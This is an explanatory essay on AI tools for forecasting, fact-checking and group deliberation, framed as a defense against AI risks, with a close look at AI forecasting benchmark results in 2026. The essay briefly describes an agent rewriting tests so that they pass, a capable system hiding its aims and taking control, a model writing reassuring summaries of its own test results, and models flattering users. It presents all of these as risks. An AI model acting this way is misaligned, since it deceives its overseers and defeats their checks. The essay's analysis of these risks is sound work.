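# AI tools for collective knowledge as a defense against AI risks

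## What these tools are and which dangers they are meant to reduce

AI tools for collective knowledge help groups of people find out what is true, check it, share it and act on it. They include tools that forecast events, check claims, trace where a statement came from, or help a large group find where its members agree. Since 2024, a few researchers have argued that such tools would also make AI less dangerous, because they expect many AI disasters to begin with people misjudging what is happening.

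Suppose a national legislature is deciding whether AI companies must let outside experts test a new system before its release. Members want a probability, with reasons, that within two years such a system could break into a power company's network without human help. The head of one AI company has told reporters that independent testers examined its newest system and found nothing to worry about, so somebody has to compare that claim with the testers' report. Several thousand citizens have sent comments or come to meetings, and the legislature needs to learn where they agree and disagree. AI systems can already help with the forecast, the fact-check and the public discussion. But they can also get all three wrong, and the company whose claim is being checked may have built the AI system the legislature uses.

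### The basic terms

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the word "epistemics" for how people make sense of the world and work out what is true. Collective epistemics is the set of processes by which a society finds out, checks, shares and acts on what is true, including scientific review, journalism, court hearings and parliamentary inquiries. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes a collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well, and counts a healthy information environment as part of it. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden, a researcher whose writing on the subject Forethought hosts, says that in a society with excellent epistemic processes, those who make the important decisions hold informed and unbiased beliefs that reflect as much of the available evidence as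 is practical. His wording covers AI systems as well as people among the decision-makers.

An epistemic tool is a product or service that helps people form accurate beliefs, and those discussed here all rely on AI. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of language models in democratic debate, contrasts a tool with an "epistemic agent", a participant whose contributions people treat as carrying weight of their own. With a tool, however sophisticated, humans keep the authority to judge what counts as a good reason. A legislator who weighs an AI forecaster's reasons is using a tool, while a colleague who simply adopts the number from the same software has handed the judgment over. The paper holds that present language models have not earned treatment as epistemic agents. Finnveden wants people eventually to be able to delegate difficult investigations to AI systems and rely on the results,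 which would go beyond using them as tools.

The dangers fall under three headings.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, an AI agent asked to make a program pass more of its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. The worry is that a far more capable system, when the stakes are higher, would hide what it was doing and take control away from people.

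Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm, including through mass manipulation. For example, a government could use AI to write propaganda tailored to each reader's fears, in quantities no human staff could produce.

Power concentration here means that a small group uses AI to gain control over political or economic decisions. For example, a company with far more computing power than its critics might respond to a damaging audit by filling the news with readable, AI-written stories about something else. This would also count as misuse, since the categories overlap. But power can also become concentrated without anyone planning an abuse. Forethought gives the example of a firm that trains an AI system partly on the firm's own profits without considering how this will bias the system's answers.

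### The kinds of tool

A forecasting tool takes a question about the future and returns a probability, usually with an explanation. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) describes a procedure in which a model reviews the analyses and probabilities of two other forecasters, then gives an updated rationale and a probability from 0 to 100, which it may leave unchanged. Developers compare such systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts.

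A fact-checking tool compares a claim with the evidence and puts a correction or missing context where readers will see it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) gives an invented example in which an article blames data centers for a water crisis and a short note beside it explains that agriculture had contaminated the water.

Other tools trace a statement through its citations to the original data, or compile track records by comparing what a person or organization has claimed over the years with what turned out to be true. For the legislature, source tracing would lead from the company head's remark to the testers' report, and a track record would show how many of its earlier safety promises the company had kept.

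An AI mediator summarizes the views in a group and drafts statements the group may agree on. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes other ways AI can support this process. Before a meeting, an AI assistant can teach each participant about the topic and the proposals. During the meeting, it can support a human mediator, find sources for disputed claims, or collect dissenting notes. The paper warns that such help can become "cooking the books" if it silences minority views or takes the decision away from the participants.

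In a December 2025 document, Forethought sketched five designs: community notes for everything, rhetoric highlighting, reliability tracking, epistemic virtue evaluations and provenance tracing. Epistemic virtue evaluations test AI systems, while the other four deal with what people and publications claim. Forethought uses the label "collective epistemics" only for these five. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), Forethought's overview of a larger series, puts on-demand forecasting under "strategic awareness" and fast facilitation of groups under "coordination tech". The broader definition given above includes all of these tools, because a society that checks claims well but cannot anticipate events or reach decisions still handles knowledge badly.

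### From a project list to design sketches

Finnveden released *Project ideas* on 3 January 2024 as part of a series for people who thought that transformative AI might arrive within about ten years. He credited many of the ideas to Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI. He was hopeful partly because developers might become more confident that an AI system is trying to report the truth than anyone can be about a human expert, although he added that this could require large advances in making AI systems do what their developers intend. He also expected cheap AI labor to make much more thorough investigations affordable. Because experimenters control what an AI system has read, they can also test whether a way of reasoning reaches the right answer on questions whose answers the system has never seen.

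The same list included ways AI could worsen people's beliefs. AI systems might become far better than humans at persuasion. People might tell their AI assistants to shield them from views they find repugnant, some of which could be correct. And once AI systems make the decisions, a person or group could hold false beliefs without losing influence, which would weaken one of the incentives to hold accurate beliefs.

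Many of the proposals concerned institutions. Finnveden suggested an organization that would use AI to review evidence on many topics and publish its reasoning as openly as GiveWell, a charity evaluator, does. He also proposed a nonpartisan government agency for AI-based policy advice, modeled on the US Congressional Budget Office, and considered laws on AI-written political content, such as a duty to cite sources or to take the same position with every voter. He argued for starting early partly on political grounds. Opponents in a controversy may agree to give AI-based methods weight while nobody knows which side the methods will favor, but once the answers are out, the losing side has a motive to call the methods unreliable.

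In May 2024, Benjamin Todd argued to would-be founders in *Project idea* that an organization using AI to improve people's ability to know what is true gets better whenever AI does, so if AI progress speeds up, its capacity to help grows faster too.

In an August 2024 essay, Finnveden divided the field into two kinds of work. One would make AI systems better at finding things out, and do so faster than their other abilities improve. The other would help information discovered by AI to spread and to receive as much trust as it deserves. He wrote mostly about the technical projects because of how the text came to be written, not because he thought them more important. He noted that the methods researchers craft by hand for these projects tend to lose their value when a later model does the same thing with more computing power, and that commercial developers would build much of the rest anyway.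 His main concern about setting up forecasting teams inside AI companies was that the technology of the time might not yet be good enough to help.

Some people started building such tools regardless. At a hackathon that the funding platform Manifund ran with Elicit, a company that makes AI research assistants, about 40 participants finished nine projects in eight hours, according to Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*. Forethought then published its five sketches on 25 December 2025 and the series overview on 5 February 2026. A day later, Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) presented the sketches to an online forum in *Some tools for collective epistemics*, hoping readers would begin to build the tools. Two follow-up essays came out by April 2026, one on how AI could improve or damage public understanding and one on what happens when AI systems do much of the development work.

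### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The second of those essays, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, revised the account of what was holding these tools back. Two years earlier, the main constraint had been the quality of the underlying models. By 2026, Forethought thought that many useful tools could probably run on existing language models, and that the main constraint was a shortage of effort to develop them. It expected that shortage to ease too, as AI systems take over more of the programming and design. Computing power would then matter more, as would two obstacles that better engineering does not remove.

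One obstacle is adoption and trust. Good tools help only if people use them, and early tools shape what people come to rely on. This creates a danger of trust lock-in, where people keep trusting a tool that doesn't deserve it because it is already widely used. The other obstacle is that some truths are hard to check. A developer can score a forecaster once the events have happened, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a conceptual argument has clarified a question or only satisfied the reader.

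Rough cost estimates support part of this diagnosis. Forethought estimated that an AI-written context note for a social media post would cost between one and ten cents, which is very little for a post with thousands of readers. Continuously screening everything one person reads would cost far more. At 30 pages an hour, 20 sentences a page and five model calls of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) for each sentence, an hour of reading would use three million tokens and cost at least a dollar, perhaps tens or hundreds. Tools that check a text once for many readers therefore cost less per reader. The estimates indicate that such tools are affordable, but they don't cover the accuracy of the output.

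In a comment on the forum copy of the other follow-up essay, *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*, one reader raised an objection about accuracy. The reader argued that AI systems already think faster and know more than any person, yet have helped surprisingly little outside fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers during training. The reader could not get a trustworthy verdict from them on whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field were reasonable, and saw hardly any improvement. Another commenter expected general reasoning to get better as models learn to monitor their own thinking.

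That is one person's experience, but it fits Forethought's distinction between answers people can check and answers they cannot. The optimistic claim of 2026 is therefore most credible for forecasting near-term events, for checking whether a cited report contains what somebody attributes to it, and for notes that many readers can rate. It is much less credible for judging whether a novel argument about the safety of a future AI system is sound, which may be the judgment the legislature wants most.

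### Informing one person and changing what everyone says

A legislator who uses a source-tracing tool may discover that the testers had only two days with the company's system, but only that legislator is then better informed. If most political reporters use the same tool, the company head can expect them to expose the exaggeration within hours, and so has a reason not to make it. People who have never heard of the tool then receive a more accurate statement too.

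Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from this change in incentives. It hopes for a high-honesty equilibrium, a stable state of public life in which lies are usually caught and punished, so people are better off being honest. Not everyone has to use the tools for this to happen. Forethought compares them to weather satellites, which improve the forecasts that millions of people see even though almost nobody looks at the satellite data. The effect depends on whether the tool reaches the people whose opinion the speaker cares about, and whether those people mind being misled.

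An experiment can show within an hour whether readers judge claims more accurately with a tool than without it. To learn whether speakers have become more honest, researchers would have to follow what politicians and companies say over months or years in places where a tool is widely used. Speakers may also adapt in unwelcome ways. Forethought expects some politicians to use subtler language once software flags the crude kind, and it notes that a public reliability score could reward people for saying only dull, safe things or for deleting old statements that have aged badly. It suggests tracking deletions and who makes interesting claims. Sources with poor scores could also attack the score or set up a rival one.

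## The argument that better public knowledge reduces several AI risks at once

If software can make politicians and companies more honest, the benefit extends across subjects. A company head who expects reporters to compare safety claims with the testers' report must also expect questions about a private deal with a ministry. A government that spreads false stories about its opponents faces the same scrutiny. Some researchers therefore think that one investment in collective epistemics would reduce the risks of misalignment, misuse and power concentration together.

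Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. The tools are accurate on the questions that matter. A forecaster with a good record on elections is of little use to the legislature if it does badly on what the next AI system will be able to do.
2. The relevant facts are within the tools' reach. If the testers' report is confidential, source tracing cannot find it.
3. The tools help truth more than manipulation. Software that detects misleading rhetoric could also help a speechwriter compose it.
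4. The people who control the tools do not bend them to their own interests.
5. The tools' verdicts on AI do not depend on the AI in doubt. A model that hides its aims from its developer might also write a reassuring summary of its own test results.
6. People adopt the tools and act on what they learn.

The argument can work even if its premises are only partly true. For example, a forecasting tool that is often wrong may still do better than officials who would otherwise guess. But if any one premise fails completely, the others may not help much, since even an excellent tool changes nothing if nobody uses it. If each of the six premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is about 26 percent.

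Supporters are cautious too. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes the field as immature, with much uncertainty about which work will help and some risk of doing harm. It suggests that a few hundred people enter the field for now.

### Misalignment as a mistake people could avoid

Finnveden's case starts from motives. Hardly anyone in power wants AI to take over, so Finnveden thinks that most of the danger comes from people underestimating risks that turn out to be real. In his later essay he calls these "unforced errors". If he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger, Finnveden writes, his own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve. (Beliefs are well calibrated when, for example, the things people call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time.)

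In the legislature's case, a forecasting tool would estimate the chance that the company's next system will evade its developers' control. Members would compare this estimate with the company's assurances and decide to require outside tests. The testers would find a fault, and the company would repair it or delay the release.

Finnveden's figure is a personal judgment, and it assumes that people already hold accurate beliefs, which the tools would first have to bring about. If they succeeded in one case out of four, a 50% reduction in risk would become a reduction of about one eighth. Finnveden also thinks that AI might become dangerous before it becomes a good adviser, because engineers soon learn whether a dangerous technology works, while policy analysts may wait years to learn whether their advice was good. He therefore wants people to speed up the development of AI that gives good advice.

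Competition is harder to fit into the argument because a competitor may understand the danger and carry on. Finnveden makes an exception for races in which the participants think losing to a rival would be about as disastrous as an AI takeover. Even then, he is fairly optimistic that countries would find a way to stop if everyone involved put the probability of takeover at 20 percent or more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is less optimistic and suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The paper also says that racing would probably promote secrecy. This would put more of the relevant facts beyond the tools' reach.

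*Racing to Ruin* (2026) helps to show what kind of knowledge would matter in a race. It models firms whose shared technological frontier creates a common risk of disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, where each holds out hoping the others will quit first. Tools that could establish whether a rival had really stopped might end such a standoff, but a better estimate of the danger would not.

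In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster but built up risk for the player. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew how long the race would last. The experiment tested whether players would respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. Falling behind pushed players toward the unsafe option. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the game did not reproduce a catastrophe that would strike everyone. The result is still another reason to doubt that a losing competitor will slow down on seeing a better risk estimate.

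*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a government either pauses completely or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Neither side can be sure of winning because it is unclear what building superintelligence would take. If that became clear, a frontrunner confident of winning might be more inclined to race. A forecasting tool could therefore discourage a race by revealing the 15 percent risk, but it could also encourage one by showing the frontrunner that it would win.

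Some people who work on epistemic tools hope that AI advisers themselves could warn against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, a rapid loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. Advisers that reasoned well and honestly might recognize the danger, and governments and companies could then coordinate around their advice. This would require systems that are powerful but not yet superhuman, and at least somewhat aligned with human aims.

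Proponents of the idea name several ways it could fail. Developers have a commercial reason to train models not to voice concerns about AI development. Models may tell each user what they want to hear. If different groups rely on different advisers, the cautious groups may stop while the rest race ahead. A critic adds that strategy, unlike mathematics or programming, offers little feedback to train on. Making models wise about strategy might therefore require making them more capable in general, which could bring the danger sooner.

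Finnveden describes two situations in which people might reasonably trust such an adviser while misalignment is still unsolved. Developers might have aligned systems at one level of ability and be worried only about stronger ones, or they might rely on AI for answers they can spot-check. He concedes that a system could pass such checks and still act against people later.

### Manipulation and the price of lying

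The argument that better public knowledge protects against manipulation relies mainly on the high-honesty equilibrium, which Forethought likens to a state of low corruption. In this equilibrium, honesty is normal, people disapprove of lies, and it is often worth someone's time to investigate a suspicious claim. In a low-honesty equilibrium, people lie so often that a lie is unremarkable and has few consequences for the liar, so lying remains worthwhile. Both states can persist because each person's best choice depends on what everyone else does.

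Suppose a speaker gains G from a lie and loses L if punished for it, and the chance of punishment is p. The speaker expects to benefit from lying when G is greater than p times L. With the invented values G = 10 and L = 50, this is true when p is below 10/50 = 0.2. Punishment requires that somebody detects the lie and that the audience cares, so p is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the audience cares.

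| Chance of detection | Chance that the audience cares | p | Expected loss | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 9 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 10 | Break-even |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 11.25 | No |

A tool that raises detection from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the liar's expected loss ninefold, but the liar still has a net gain of 1. Even with perfect detection, the liar only breaks even. If detection is 0.9, a small rise in the audience's concern, from 0.2 to 0.25, makes honesty the better policy.

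The model can also show why there may be two stable states. Suppose two countries have the same technology and the same 0.5 chance of detecting a lie, but audiences care more about lies where lies are rare. In the mostly honest country, audiences care with probability 0.8, so p is 0.4 and honesty is the better strategy. In the country used to lying, they care with probability 0.2, so p is 0.1 and lying is the better strategy. To move the second country toward honesty, something has to raise p above 0.2. Lies would then become rarer, audiences would care more about those that remained, and p would rise further.

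The result depends on when the lie is exposed. In the model, the liar keeps the gain of 10 even after exposure, as a company head does when a false claim has already won over investors. If exposure comes early enough to cancel the gain, the threshold falls to 10/60, or about 0.167, and a p of 0.18 is enough to deter the lie. Faster checking would help with a problem Forethought complains about, which is that chief executives mislead people about what their AI can do because they know the hype will fade before anyone holds them to account.

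False positives also weaken the incentive to be honest. If a tool with a detection rate of 0.9 also wrongly flags 15 percent of honest statements, lying raises the risk of punishment by only 0.75 times the chance that the audience cares. If that chance is 0.25, the increase is 0.1875, and lying is again the better choice for the speaker. People who post anonymously have almost no reputation to lose, so L is close to zero for them however good detection becomes. Forethought's description of the high-honesty equilibrium therefore applies mainly to speakers whose names are known.

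Whether audiences care is a question for evidence on adoption, but one reader's comment on Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* suggests why getting them to care might be the harder part. The commenter treats good collective knowledge as roughly the product of people trying to understand and being able to, and suspects that trying matters more. People who feel threatened look for allies, and then repeat claims to show loyalty. Propagandists can exploit this without getting anybody to believe a particular falsehood, by producing so many convincing fakes that people correctly conclude they can't tell what is true and give up trying.

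### Power concentration and the case for cross-cutting measures

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made the broadest case for prioritizing these tools in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. She worries that a handful of people could take control of every important political decision before everyone else understands what is happening. Almost nobody wants this, so people would presumably join forces to prevent it if they understood in time. But events could move too fast for them to follow, or powerful groups could deliberately spread confusion.

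In her scenario for the United States, elections continue. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, but they increasingly delegate this work to biased AI systems run by big technology companies, and candidates who suit those companies win. Voters receive generous state handouts while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Citizens' votes no longer matter, but no single event makes this clear to them.

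Epistemic tools would interrupt this by giving journalists, judges and legislators evidence of the bias while they can still act on it. They may not have long, because AI could remove an existing check on power. Anyone who wants to stage a coup or run a huge company today needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse, but Hadshar expects AI to end that need.

She favors epistemic measures because they help in several scenarios at once. They could expose both a planned seizure of power and a slow accumulation of wealth and influence. They would also help against gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems take over people's roles in the economy and public life until humans have little influence left. Alignment audits that search a model for secret loyalty to its developer could prevent a company from staging a coup, but they would do little about gradual disempowerment. They might even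 remove a check on an abusive government, if a well-meaning company had planned to use hidden controls to switch off systems that the government was misusing.

Hadshar also thinks a seizure of power might come late in a long and messy process, by which time plans for protecting today's institutions could be irrelevant. Few people have studied the problem, and she acknowledges that she is uncertain. She is more confident in the general aim than in particular tools such as AI fact-checkers and forecasters.

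Better knowledge would not remove every obstacle she sees. In a summary of the interview, its host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, lists a lack of transparency about AI capabilities and backroom deals. She also lists the difficulty of telling ordinary corruption from a permanent shift of power. Better tools could help with both. But the list also includes enormous returns on capital, which could make many of today's elites richer and less inclined to resist, even if they understood what was happening. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that the economic forces behind the problem, including the replacement of human workers, may be very strong and hard to change.

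### Where the benefits come apart

A tool that exposes propaganda well may still miss misalignment. Propaganda consists of public statements, which a checker can compare with public sources, but the evidence that a model has unintended aims may exist only in its internal workings or in the company's private logs. The company head may also sincerely believe that the system is safe. Deterring lies does not prevent sincere mistakes, and Finnveden attributes most of the takeover risk to mistakes. The high-honesty equilibrium therefore addresses manipulation directly, but it reduces misalignment risk only to the extent that companies would otherwise conceal what they know.

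Good forecasts can also increase the power of whoever holds them. Forethought calls this epistemic power concentration, in which the owner of the best tools turns better information into financial or political gains and uses its lead to stay ahead. Without lying to anyone, a company could predict which regulations would pass, invest accordingly and know which legislators to approach first. A government with authoritarian leanings could use similar tools to plan a permanent hold on power.

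Finnveden especially wants AI companies and governments to have excellent epistemic tools, because their decisions will matter most when transformative AI arrives. Such tools might make them less likely to release a misaligned system by mistake, but would also strengthen organizations that are already powerful. He therefore argues that companies, governments and opposition parties may need access at about the same time, so that each can check the others.

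Tools that help groups act together raise a similar problem. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the example of automated negotiation for AI companies and countries. *Racing to Ruin* suggests that rivals in a dangerous race would need to reach an agreement. But Hadshar points out that software that helps citizens coordinate could also help coup plotters.

### Why early differences might grow

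Forethought considers early work unusually valuable because it thinks good and bad epistemics both reinforce themselves. People with reliable information and good methods of reasoning can more easily recognize how to improve both, while people with distorted information may reject the sources that could correct it. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of good epistemics reinforcing themselves. For bad epistemics, it cites cults that cut members off from doubting relatives, and Scientology, which treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy.

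AI adds two feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text from earlier models, so both accurate and inaccurate output can carry over into the next generation. Users also form expectations from early systems, which affects what kind of AI they will later pay for.

Forethought concedes that several forces push the other way. Maintaining good public knowledge takes effort, which people have little reason to make while things are going well. Distorting it takes willing helpers and may provoke opposition. Liars adapt to better checking, while people who lose trust in their sources build new ways of establishing the truth. Improvement and decline both have limits as well. Some events remain unpredictable however good the tools are, and people can be misled only so far and can often compare what they hear with direct experience or with reports from other countries.

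Forethought replies that AI may weaken these correcting forces. Automated labor makes it cheaper to keep improving or distorting public knowledge, while institutions adapt at human speed. People who get nearly all their information through AI could also lose contact with outside sources. The historical examples make it credible that such feedback loops exist, but they don't show that the loops will overpower the correcting forces. Forethought claims only that an outcome much better or much worse than the historical range is "decently likely".

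The paper also suggests that the runaway effect may be stronger in the bad direction. In one sketch, employees slip into closed AI information bubbles before their employers or regulators respond. In the other, people begin to trace sources and flag rhetoric by default, and politicians adapt by using subtler language. The change still helps because sources are hard to fake, so its success depends more on a technology that favors defense than on a runaway improvement in reasoning.

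Another reason to start early is that, as Finnveden notes, trust takes a long time to earn. An institution that people should be able to rely on years from now may need to start building its track record now. The first institution to fill a niche may also keep a semi-permanent advantage over later competitors, and trust lock-in could begin this way.

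## AI forecasting as early warning of AI dangers

A legislature might want to know how likely it is that, within two years, an AI system could break into a power company's network without human help. An AI forecaster can give a probability in minutes. In 2026, such systems caught up or nearly caught up with very good human forecasters on questions about the next few months. It is less clear that the legislature should rely on the forecast, because disasters caused by AI are rarer and further off than most events in forecasting competitions, and forecasters have a poor record on questions about AI.

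### How an AI forecaster reaches a number

A question such as whether an AI system could break into a company's network needs exact wording before anyone can forecast it. "Could break into" might mean that testers see a system succeed on a simulated network, or that a real company reports an intrusion. Forethought imagines a tool that proposes several precise versions, forecasts each one and explains how the answers may differ from what the user had in mind.

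Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe what happens next in the system of Cassi, a forecasting company:

1. The system breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries. For the power company, one sub-question might be how often current AI systems succeed in tests on simulated networks.
2. A search service fetches up-to-date material.
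3. The system discards whatever is irrelevant or too old.
4. Several language models each make a forecast. The version described used two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.
5. Another model analyzes their reasoning and produces a single probability.
6. If the question comes from a prediction platform such as Polymarket, where the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability, the system compares its forecast with that price. When the two differ a lot, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

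A simpler design from the AI company xAI tied with Cassi's entry in early 2026. xAI gave its model the question, web search and a programming tool, then averaged eight forecasts.

A bot's instructions also affect its forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs dozens of bots that use different language models but the same prompt. Each bot must state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in "no" and a scenario that ends in "yes" before it gives a probability. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible for questions about elections and fuel prices but may be bad for questions about AI.

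### How the Brier score grades a forecast

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. A low average score over many questions requires good calibration. It also requires giving higher probabilities to the events that occur than to those that don't, which *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) calls resolution.

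The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the same for every forecaster because it comes from randomness in the world. The term (f − q)² measures the forecaster's error and is zero only when the forecast f equals the true probability q.

Some questions are harder than others, so scores on different question sets must be adjusted before they can be compared. ForecastBench, the benchmark on which Cassi competes, subtracts a measure of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score. For questions from prediction platforms, that measure is the Brier score of the market price. Since March 2026, ForecastBench has published results as a Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect foresight and 50 is the score for answering 50% to every question.

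### The results of 2026

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions about events whose outcomes are not yet known. Tests on past events have become hard to trust because models may already have the answers. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that two GPT-6 models claimed to know the outcomes of most test-period Polymarket questions and were correct on about 98 percent of those. Telling a model to forget the outcomes doesn't reliably help, according to work cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026).

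Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and the other half come from prediction platforms. In early 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI entries by 0.017 Brier points. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected AI to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

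In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy gap between AI models and superforecasters had probably closed. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster forecast, which no AI system with a named developer had done before. A test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave p = 0.41, meaning that if they were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. This does not prove that they are equally accurate. On a preliminary leaderboard limited to data-series questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters. The institute says the results fit parity better than superiority because the uncertainty ranges overlap so much.

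The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines, ended on 5 September with AI systems in first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Its questions included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centers. The Hindustan Times reported that the winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It added that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with a competing AI company calls such successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

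In a stricter test between January and April 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with excellent records and the ten best bots on 99 questions. It had chosen the bots by their results on other questions. For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals' probability. Zero means equal performance, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

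| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals did. At −1.25, the shortfall is about 1 percent, which is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.247). Still, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, and the professional team was ahead on 64 percent of the questions, although the bots often won by larger margins. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's comments, while the bots had 90 minutes.

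### Whether the scores measure judgment

The sharpest criticism of ForecastBench comes from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the result. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, although teams do better than individuals. AI systems have kept improving since then, and they answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute admits that its statistical method for comparing the two becomes less reliable with time. It plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and until those results are out, its claim that AI systems match superforecasters depends on the 2024 forecasts. Metaculus's comparison avoids this problem because the human and AI teams answered the same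 questions in the same weeks, and its result was also close to even.

According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters surveyed by the institute also warned that developers enter so many systems that one may eventually beat the human score by luck. Others complained that too many questions concern weather, sports and finance, where quick access to data matters more than judgment. Good Judgment makes the same complaint about the supposedly harder market questions, which have included whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo.

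Some AI systems may merely copy market prices. ForecastBench gives participants the market price with each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with public code, tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted the price unchanged. None did reliably better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest, and separate tests favored each of them over the price. Copying the price would score about 70.9 on the Brier Index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so the prices gave the AI systems no special advantage.

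*AIA Forecaster* (2025) offers more evidence that AI forecasts can contain information the market has missed. Its system was less accurate than the market consensus, but combining the two was more accurate than the consensus alone. However, Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own output, had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

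Copying market prices is more of a problem for the legislature than in a contest, because the legislature may need a forecast on a question with no active market, such as whether an AI system could break into a power company's network. When the Forecasting Research Institute ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price, the median score was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely above the score for answering 50% every time. Those models had no search tools, so the score of a system like Cassi's would presumably fall less without the price, but ForecastBench has no such paired test for outside entries.

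The benchmark also has only yes-or-no questions, but a legislature may need to know how much damage to expect. The institute plans to add quantile questions, which ask for the value that an outcome has a given chance of falling below. AI forecasters do not seem to be especially weak on numeric questions. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warned that the samples were small, and only nine questions were multiple choice.

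Based on these results, AI forecasts are a reasonable substitute for a panel of skilled people on ordinary short-term questions, and they cost far less. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one company charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. These results may not apply to every subject, because *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that the skill of language models varied greatly with the subject of the question and how the experimenters asked it.

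### Forecasters have underestimated AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that came about:

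| What happened | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

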